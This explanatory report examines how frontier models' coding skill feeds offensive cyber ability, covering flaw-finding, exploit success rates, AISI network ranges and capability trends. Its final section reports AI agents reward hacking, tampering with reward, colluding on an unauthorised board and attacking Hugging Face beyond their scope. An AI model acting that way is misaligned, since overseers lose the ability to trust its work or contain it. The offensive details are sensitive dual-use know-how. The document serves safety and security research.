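Someone repairing a large program or looking for a vulnerability in it first has to find the part that matters, usually in code that other people wrote. When Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview, they had the model rank each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defined constants got a 1, and one that handled logins or read raw data from the internet might get a 5. The testers then started separate agents on the highest-ranked files. To rank files, a model has to work out from the code what each one does, as a coding agent does when it looks for the cause of a reported bug.

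The next step is guessing and checking, and an old flaw in the video library FFmpeg is a good example. A video frame consists of one or more slices, which FFmpeg numbers with a counter that has no practical upper limit. But it also records the slice numbers in a table whose entries cannot go above 65,535, and it uses that highest number to mean "no slice here". Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so they never reach that number. A video deliberately made with enough slices could reach it, and the program would then write data outside the memory meant for it. Automated testing tools and human reviewers had missed this flaw for 16 years. A model that is good at spotting two files with conflicting versions of a rule, as the agent did in the discount example, has a fair chance of spotting two parts of a program that use the same number to mean different things.

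Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, saw similar behaviour in an attack on a simulated company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI watched both models form their own hypotheses, test them and adapt when they met unfamiliar problems. A coding company wants the same habits in an agent that has to track down a bug without help.

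Persistence also helps with both programming and attacking software. Carlini and colleagues ran their agent about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. A single attempt can also take many hours. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian's, puts GPT-6.2 Astra's average attempt at the AISI network at 15 hours. A model that loses track of its plan after an hour could not finish such an attack or a week's worth of programming, so when companies train agents to work for longer, the agents get better at both.

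Finally, an automatic signal can tell the agent whether it has succeeded. Test suites do this for repairs, and tools such as AddressSanitizer do it for memory flaws by reporting when a program touches memory it should not. Anthropic sent 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to the makers of Firefox, and all were real. Other flaws are harder to confirm. If a shop lets one customer read another's invoices, for example, the program does not crash, and only someone who knows what the shop intended can tell that anything is wrong. A model may therefore be worse at finding other flaws than its record on memory flaws suggests.

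The overlap between coding skill and attacking skill is also weaker when an attacker tries to exploit a flaw they have already found. An exploit has to make the flawed program do something specific, often despite several layers of protection. A month before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and its success rate at building exploits on its own was close to zero. Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits, and in one case combined four flaws into a single attack on a web browser.

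General improvement could still explain the sudden change. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps that must all work. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time would succeed in less than 1% of attempts and look almost incapable. At 90% per step, it would succeed in about 35% of attempts, and at 99%, in about 90%. This is a simplification, since an agent in a real attack can often go back and try again, but a moderate gain in reliability can still look like a new ability.

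### Did Anthropic train Mythos Preview to attack?

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". If that is wrong, and the skill at attacking software comes mostly from special training, a company could omit that training and sell the coding model with much less worry.

The word "explicitly" still allows for indirect training. Fixing security flaws is a normal part of software work, so a large collection of repairs will include many security fixes, each shown next to the flaw it corrects. A company could train on thousands of these and still truthfully say that it had not explicitly trained its model to attack. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data to see how many such examples it contains. In its Transparency Hub entry on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication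 and classification", which gives little idea of what the data contained.

Anthropic made a similar claim about a later model, Claude Opus 5. The system card describes it as a general-purpose model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and says that any cyber skill "likely reflects general capability gains". The word "likely" suggests that Anthropic inferred the cause rather than isolating it in an experiment. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, thinks the model is weaker at cyber offence than Anthropic's strongest ones "in part by avoiding relevant training". If he is right, the choice of training tasks affects cyber skill, and the stronger models may have had more of the relevant training. But he also attributes part of the gap to the model's size, and outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributes.

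OpenAI says it "purposely fine-tuned" GPT-5.4-Cyber to add cyber capabilities. Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained to find zero-days and chain exploits, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. These models also refuse less, so a higher score might only mean that the model agreed to do more of the tasks. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Cyber beat the ordinary GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, including those that Astra did not refuse. Special training therefore seems to add skill, though the comparison is OpenAI's own.

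But the advantage of special training may not last long. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026 and released two general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, twelve days later. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes their system card, which describes them as the most capable models OpenAI had released for cybersecurity tasks. Taken literally, this means they are more capable than GPT-6 Cyber. This is the best public evidence for Anthropic's account, because general models seem to have overtaken a specialist one so quickly. However, OpenAI may have put some of the specialist's training tasks into the general models' training, just as Xiaomi includes security tasks in its training.

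Anthropic's account is probably right on the point that matters most to a company deciding what to build. A model that reads code well, reasons about it and works alone for many hours will be able to find serious flaws even if nobody trained it to. It is less certain that such a model would build exploits as well as Mythos Preview does. To find out, a company would have to train two versions of a frontier model, one with security-related tasks and one without, and publish how both performed.

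### Can a company separate the two skills?

Anthropic has tried to remove some of a model's skill at attacking software while keeping its coding ability. In April 2026, a week after it introduced Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and said that during its training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to lower cyber ability more than other abilities. Anthropic did not say in the announcement how it had done this or how well it had worked.

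The published scores don't show what effect the experiment had on Opus 4.7's ability to attack software. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 solved 64.3% of the problems on SWE-bench Pro, up from 53.4% for Opus 4.6, so the experiment did not prevent a large gain in coding. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, according to the security blogger jcmunera. But Mythos Preview was generally more capable and would probably have scored higher anyway. A more useful comparison would be with a version of Opus 4.7 trained the same way but without the experiment.

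Anthropic's later products suggest that it has not found a way to remove a model's ability to attack software without harming its coding. Fable 5.2, the version anyone can buy, is still Mythos 5.2 with safeguards around it. Anthropic would have had good reason to remove the ability from that version if it could, because a model without it is safer than one that has it behind a filter.

Another approach is to filter exploit code and accounts of attacks out of the training data before pre-training starts. The model might then know fewer established techniques, but much of this material also teaches defence. A bug report explains how a flaw works so that someone can fix it, and a patch shows the flawed line next to the corrected one. If a company removed all of this material, its model would probably write less secure code. If it removed only the exploits, the model could still read a program,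 guess where it might fail and run it to check, as Mythos Preview did with FFmpeg. An agent with internet access could also look up the missing techniques. Filtering may therefore work better against building exploits, which depends more on specialist knowledge, than against finding flaws.

A company can also leave security tasks out of reinforcement learning. Anthropic, for example, says it did not specifically train Opus 5 for cyber tasks. The model loses little ordinary coding ability this way, but the company gives up a skill that security customers pay for and that competitors are training their models in.

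OpenAI kept GPT-6 Cyber's ability to attack software but tried to limit where the model uses it. The company says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. The Vanguard USA reports that this training included a simulation modelled on the summer's Hugging Face break-in. In a test with a tempting service outside the permitted scope, the model left the service alone 99.93% of the time without special safety instructions and every time with them, according to Help Net Security. That is a good result when the user is honest, but the training protects much less against a user who lies about which systems they have permission to attack, because that user sets the scope.

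Refusal training is the most common method, and it leaves the skill in place. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the institute turned off the cyber safeguards before testing. The models then broke into the simulated network, so the ability was available to anyone who could get past the safeguards. Refusals can also weaken as a model changes. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after seeing the models become less resistant to jailbreaks. At launch, OpenAI planned to offer reduced cyber refusals only to the smaller group with separate approval for Daybreak Red.

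Stricter refusals also hinder defenders who need a demonstration exploit to test a fix. In August, before either Astra model was on sale, Axios reported that many defenders already faced high refusal rates across frontier models. GPT-6.2's tighter rules will probably add to the problem, because an attacker could send the same request as a defender and the model cannot reliably distinguish the two. A volunteer who maintains a widely used library and is not in Daybreak Red will probably have to write the exploit by hand or get it from an open-weight model that refuses less.

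## How much has offensive ability grown alongside coding ability?

Offensive ability has grown quickly, and faster than some of the people who measure it expected. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could find flaws in the Firefox browser but rarely turned one into a working exploit. By December, two OpenAI models could take over a well-protected simulated company network with no human help. Coding scores rose over the same months, but it is much harder to show that better coding caused the growth in offensive ability.

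### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

Anthropic tested how well two of its models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, could exploit the same flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed them all in the next version. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 built working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it built 181. In 29 further attempts, it gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values a program is working on at that moment, and this is often a late step towards a full exploit.

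These exploits worked in a JavaScript shell, which runs the engine by itself. A browser also has a sandbox, a barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, so an attacker would usually need another flaw to take over someone's machine. The flaws also all came from one part of one program, so the result does not mean that Mythos Preview was 90 times better at attacking software in general.

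In another test, which covers far more software, Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, the public collection from which Xiaomi took its training tasks. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it causes on a five-tier scale. Tier 1 is a basic crash, and tier 5 gives the attacker complete control over which instructions the program runs next.

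Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two lowest tiers, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5, all in fully patched software. That is a little over twice as many minor crashes, plus complete control of ten programs, where Opus 4.6 took control of none. The ten takeovers came from 7,000 runs, or only one in every 700. At $20 a run, about what Anthropic paid in its search of OpenBSD, each takeover would cost about $14,000.

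Anthropic designed and graded both tests itself, though it had outside security contractors check 198 of Mythos Preview's bug reports. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. This check supports Anthropic's claims about finding flaws more than its claims about exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues also report that Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a widely used program for running virtual machines but could not build a working exploit for it.

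In OpenAI's testing, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. But the flaws were public, so the training data might have included explanations of them and even finished exploits. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026.

On what appears to be the same test, GPT-6 Astra ran code of its choice in 31.5% of attempts, according to Infobae's account of the system card for the GPT-6.2 models. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 53.5% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5%. The drop from 100% to 31.5% is a good reason to distrust the older benchmark, although memorisation may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws may also be harder.

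The newer test has only 20 flaws, so a gain of 22 percentage points amounts to between four and five flaws that GPT-6.2 Astra could exploit reliably and GPT-6 Astra could not exploit at all. The test may also be becoming outdated. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about three months after the last flaw became public, so some explanations of the flaws may have reached its training data.

Memorisation does not explain everything OpenAI saw, though. While working on the known flaws, GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days in V8 and used them in an exploit. In a separate assessment led by security experts, it built an attack on a hardened browser. As soon as the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI based Astra's Critical rating partly on that assessment.

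### Attacks on simulated company networks

Most of these tests involve a single program. A real attacker usually has to get through a whole network, which means finding machines, stealing passwords and using each foothold to reach the next. AISI builds cyber ranges to measure this. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to capture, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates a human would need about 20 hours to complete them.

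AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

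Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company network because they had no security staff or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, but AISI could not say how the model would do against strong defences.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's authority on computer security, helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research and keeps its office, management and research systems in three separate groups. The company has automated protection on its machines, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated computer for administrators. Unlike in its earlier ranges, AISI planted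 no route for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

The agent starts on a computer with attack tools and a network connection but no password. It must recover the password hash of the chief administrator account in the research systems. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on a Windows network an attacker can often log in with the hash alone. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical times and costs.

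| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, but it may not always succeed, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would also succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is still far too large to be luck.

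The models did have some unintended help. A mistake in the range's router let them disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur reports that AISI said this amounted to starting inside an already compromised network, though without login details. AISI had also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that makes passwords and hashes harder to steal from memory, because it did not work well in the simulation. This may have made some steps easier.

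The range had no security team either, human or AI, and AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, therefore warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Such a team would have many chances to notice a model that works for 15 hours and makes many failed attempts.

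In other ways the test may understate the danger. AISI thinks that better tools around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. Haigh pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models found routes nobody had deliberately built into the network, so it is hard to dismiss the test as a puzzle with a known answer. AISI considers the findings consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical, according to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

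Evaluators also have to check how a model reached its goal. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that takes a shortcut to the answer can look more skilled than it is, though the ability to find shortcuts is also useful to an attacker.

### Real products and fully hardened targets

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI to try GPT-6 Astra on real products. Its main test, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular sorts the challenges by expected difficulty before testing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol.

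| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges. It found a zero-day in a popular open-source database that would let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it. It also found a flaw in an up-to-date phone that let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. It took control of a browser's JavaScript engine too, but Irregular had turned off the sandbox, so in normal use an attacker would need another flaw.

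Irregular concludes that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. GPT-6.2 Astra did no better on these, leaving the 15 hardest challenges unsolved, according to Infobae. However, the difficulty labels are a poor guide to what models will solve next. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Models may therefore solve challenges that human experts rate Elite sooner than those experts expect.

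Irregular's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. The two companies may define "hardened" differently, because browsers and operating systems vary widely in how well their makers have protected them. OpenAI's experts may also have set up the problem in a way that helped the model. Both ways to reach Critical under OpenAI's framework involve attacks on hardened targets, so it matters a lot which targets count as hardened.

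On another Irregular test, which asks a model to carry out long attacks from start to finish, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. In a set of smaller tasks, Astra's score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. The ranges leave out this skill because they have no defenders, but it matters a great deal in an attack on a company that has them.

Real attackers do not seem to be using most of this ability yet. The NCSC has seen more break-ins with autonomous AI tools since September 2026, but UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the tools exploit simple weaknesses such as guessable passwords. According to the NCSC, the attackers were not using new vulnerabilities. But a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes. These are also only the detected attacks, and a skilled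 intruder with a zero-day is less likely to be detected.

### How fast is offensive ability growing?

A range is a poor way to measure a trend if no model can solve it in the summer and two models solve it every time by December. AISI therefore also uses a set of narrower tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code, and estimates how long a human expert would need for each one. It then calculates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year, which would take the best model from 16 minutes to about an hour and a half.

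AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this capability was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

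Lyptus Research, a separate group, tested models with the help of ten professional security experts. It found that offensive cyber ability has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering time horizons, using data from METR, a non-profit research group.

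| Estimate | Type of task | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | cyber | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | cyber | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | cyber | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | cyber | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's data, since late 2024 | software | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The exact figures are not very reliable. AISI's estimates for long tasks depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and human experts have been timed completing few of them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so these tasks can't measure how much longer a task it could complete. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep old and new models comparable, but allows up to 100 million on the cyber ranges, where the newest models gain most from the extra tokens. A different limit would therefore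 give different horizons and perhaps a different doubling time.

The direction is much more certain. Leaving out any one model moves AISI's February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and Lyptus found something similar in its own tests. AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026 and progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's Romanian report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Open-weight models are following the same trend, some months behind.

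### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said the model was too dangerous for general release, a claim that also made the product look impressive. Sceptics soon had a good argument against the claim, because GPT-5.5 came out within weeks and did about as well on many tests, and no catastrophe followed. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on AISI's hardest set of tasks, at 71.4% against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also described the two models as similar.

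In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them on building exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. These estimates are highly uncertain. The 90% intervals are 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5, so they overlap slightly.

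Epoch AI found two reasons why people had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some of the tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, whereas Anthropic's partners received a stronger version in April. Models also already scored close to the maximum on many of the older benchmarks, which left little room for a better model to score higher.

Anthropic's claim about finding flaws has weaker support than its claim about exploiting them. No benchmark for finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations had recorded. The total was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in free use at the time, and a much bigger search will find more flaws even with last year's model.

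The maintainers of curl, a very widely used program for transferring data, provided a better test, because they had already searched their code with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. One clean project cannot settle the matter, since curl may simply have had few flaws left. But a startup called AISLE also claims that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had shown off. (Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.)

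So the sceptics were largely right about finding flaws but wrong about exploiting them. Anthropic's own crash test fits this reading, since minor crashes roughly doubled while complete takeovers went from none to ten. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5 proves little, because OpenAI sold that model with safeguards. Mythos Preview also helped defenders by better judging which flaws were serious and raising fewer false alarms, which saves time for the people who have to check every report.

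### Do gains in coding cause the gains in attacking?

AISI's 4.7 months for cyber tasks is close to METR's 4.2 months for software, but this doesn't show that progress in coding and progress in attacking helped each other. Any two abilities that improve with every generation of models will appear to rise together. Over the same period, companies used more computing power, trained their models to reason for longer and gave them better tools, and any of these changes could have improved both abilities.

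A proper experiment would start with two copies of the same partly trained model. Researchers would train one on coding tasks and the other on, say, mathematics until both scored the same on tests of general ability, then give both the same cyber tests. *Feyospace-v1* partly approximates this by comparing models within the same family, and reports mixed results for coding-oriented training, but models in the same family can still differ in general ability.

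The Zero Energy runs are more direct evidence that coding matters. Help Net Security reports that the Astra models built or repaired their own tools while attacking the hardened services, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. At least part of the attack therefore required the ability to write and debug programs, but the runs don't show how much of the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol came from coding skill.

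Results on Irregular's smaller tasks also suggest that coding training improves offensive ability. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the score for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the skill closest to programming, rose from 85% to 100%, while the score for evasion did not change. If a general rise in intelligence were improving every skill equally, evasion should have improved too. But the whole set has only 22 tasks, so a few unusual ones could produce this pattern.

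Two other results fit less well. AISI calculates that adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortens the software doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months, although the model was far above AISI's trend for cyber tasks. That suggests its attack skills jumped further than its software skills, though a single model has a limited effect on a fitted trend. GPT-6.2 Sol came within three percentage points of GPT-6.2 Astra on the browser flaws, even though OpenAI judged that only Astra could speed up AI research enough to count as High. The gap would probably be larger if exploit skill simply followed ability at technical work.

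AISI's view, as The Decoder reports it, is that cyber ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general gains in areas such as autonomy and programming. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, and it does not separate the effect of programming from that of autonomy. If coding training is the main cause, a company could lower the risk by doing less of it, but its product would be worse. If autonomy and general reasoning matter more, a company that stopped selling coding agents would still end up with a model that is good at breaking into computers.

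## Does training at speed produce models that break rules?

A model that is good at breaking into computers is more dangerous if it also ignores the limits its users set. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic ignored such limits during security tests and got into the systems of real companies. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies partly blamed their reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a training task with its files, tools and automatic check. Companies need a great many environments, and if they rush to build them to keep up with rivals, some will probably reward the wrong thing.

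### How a broken task teaches cheating

Suppose a model has to write a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the check runs it on 0, 10 and 100 degrees. The answers should be 32, 50 and 212, but whoever wrote the check typed 221 by mistake, so a correct program fails. The model makes eight attempts. Seven use the right formula and get no reward. The eighth opens the file containing the check, writes a program that returns 32, 50 and 221 for those three inputs, and passes.

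Under DeepSeek's formula, the cheating attempt scores +2.65 and each honest one −0.38. Training therefore makes the model more likely to look up the expected answers and slightly less likely to do the conversion properly. If the check had been correct, all eight attempts would have passed and the model would have learned nothing from them. Impossible tasks are especially harmful because only cheating can earn a reward on them.

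One broken temperature converter does little damage, but a long training run may include hundreds of flawed tasks. Although the tasks differ, looking for the check before doing the work helps with many of them, and training reinforces the trick each time it works.

### Can cheating on tests lead to worse behaviour?

In November 2025, Anthropic published MacDiarmid and colleagues' *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested whether this kind of cheating stays confined to the tasks where models learn it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a follow-up from AISI by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes the study. After pre-training, the models went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. Those that learned to cheat on these tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Researchers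 call this emergent misalignment, because nobody directly rewarded the wider misbehaviour.

One remedy is inoculation prompting, or telling the model during training that a particular shortcut is allowed. In the temperature task, the instructions might say that any way of passing the check is fine. Cheating still earns a reward, but it no longer breaks a rule, so the model gets less practice at breaking rules. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, says the company uses this method as a backup and that it helps protect against emergent misalignment. But when Anthropic tested its training monitors, they missed one hack because the prompt had described it as permissible.

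Anthropic ran a larger experiment in 2026, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It deliberately trained a model the size of its Opus products on 80 real environments that it knew models could cheat on. The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations, it attacked other companies' systems, tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models.

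The before-and-after comparison makes this good evidence that reward hacking can cause much worse behaviour. However, the researchers used only environments they knew to be hackable, while an ordinary training run mixes flawed tasks with many sound ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much harm a small share of flawed tasks would do. The model also appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader to satisfy.

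### The quality of Anthropic's training tasks

Anthropic found problems in its real training too. In February 2026, it noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to add too many caveats to its answers, because this raised its score on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed training from an earlier copy of the model, discarding three days of reinforcement learning.

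By spring, Anthropic was producing environments "faster than our systems could vet them". In April it froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings, and returned them to use only after fixing them. Some flawed environments still got through, sometimes because human reviewers had dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm.

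Anthropic also checks environments before training starts, but says it has not measured how well this works. It has tested the monitors that run during training, and they caught about 90% of a varied set of reward hacks. The hacks they did not reliably catch included attempts that completed only the graded part of a task. A customer might miss this too, since the work would look finished.

In about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, another error gave the code that calculated rewards access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Researchers read this text to check whether a model is cheating. Anthropic tries not to reward or punish what the model writes there, because the model might learn to leave out the incriminating parts. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the safety research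 group Redwood Research, points out that the same error had affected two earlier models. A different error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after that one.

### A model that cheated too much to measure

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much cheating can distort a measurement of ability. METR gave the model software tasks to estimate its time horizon at a 50% success rate, rather than the 80% AISI used. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness (METR, 2026). In one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

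| How METR counted the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, because excluding the cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The lowest figure may be too low, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats, so another tester might get a different rate.

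This is a problem for companies that compete on coding scores, because a model that cheats more may appear to be the better programmer on a benchmark with no check for cheating. OpenAI gains little from a higher score if customers then find that their software does not work, but they see the score before they find that out.

### What happened at Hugging Face

Sol was also one of the models in OpenAI's July tests, though an unreleased research model caused most of the damage. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone.

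Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but took part because they expected it to help the group.

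Most of the trouble began with tasks that the agents could not solve. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700.

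Many of the agents already had a way to produce the flag without solving the task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's score. As in the temperature task, but on a much larger scale, agents that could not do the work concentrated on the check instead.

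OpenAI thinks training contributed to the behaviour. It reviewed a training run that had helped produce the research model and found that complex forms of cheating had become more common and had earned rewards. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package copied the original and received a high score. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so this part of the explanation comes only from OpenAI.

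The records were so long that the three investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, which also weakens their account because Sol had taken part in the attack. They found no case in which Sol had lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

OpenAI's decision to run the test with reduced safeguards also mattered. In a later test, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less frequent. A model that learned to cheat in training may still rarely cheat in ordinary use.

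### Can training remove the behaviour?

Models that learned to cheat from their rewards might learn to stop if given different ones. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the temperature task, such a grader would reward a model for reporting the typing error. Anthropic put Mythos Preview in environments that penalise it for exceeding its permissions and don't reward it for finishing the task, so it gains nothing there by hiding the same violation better.

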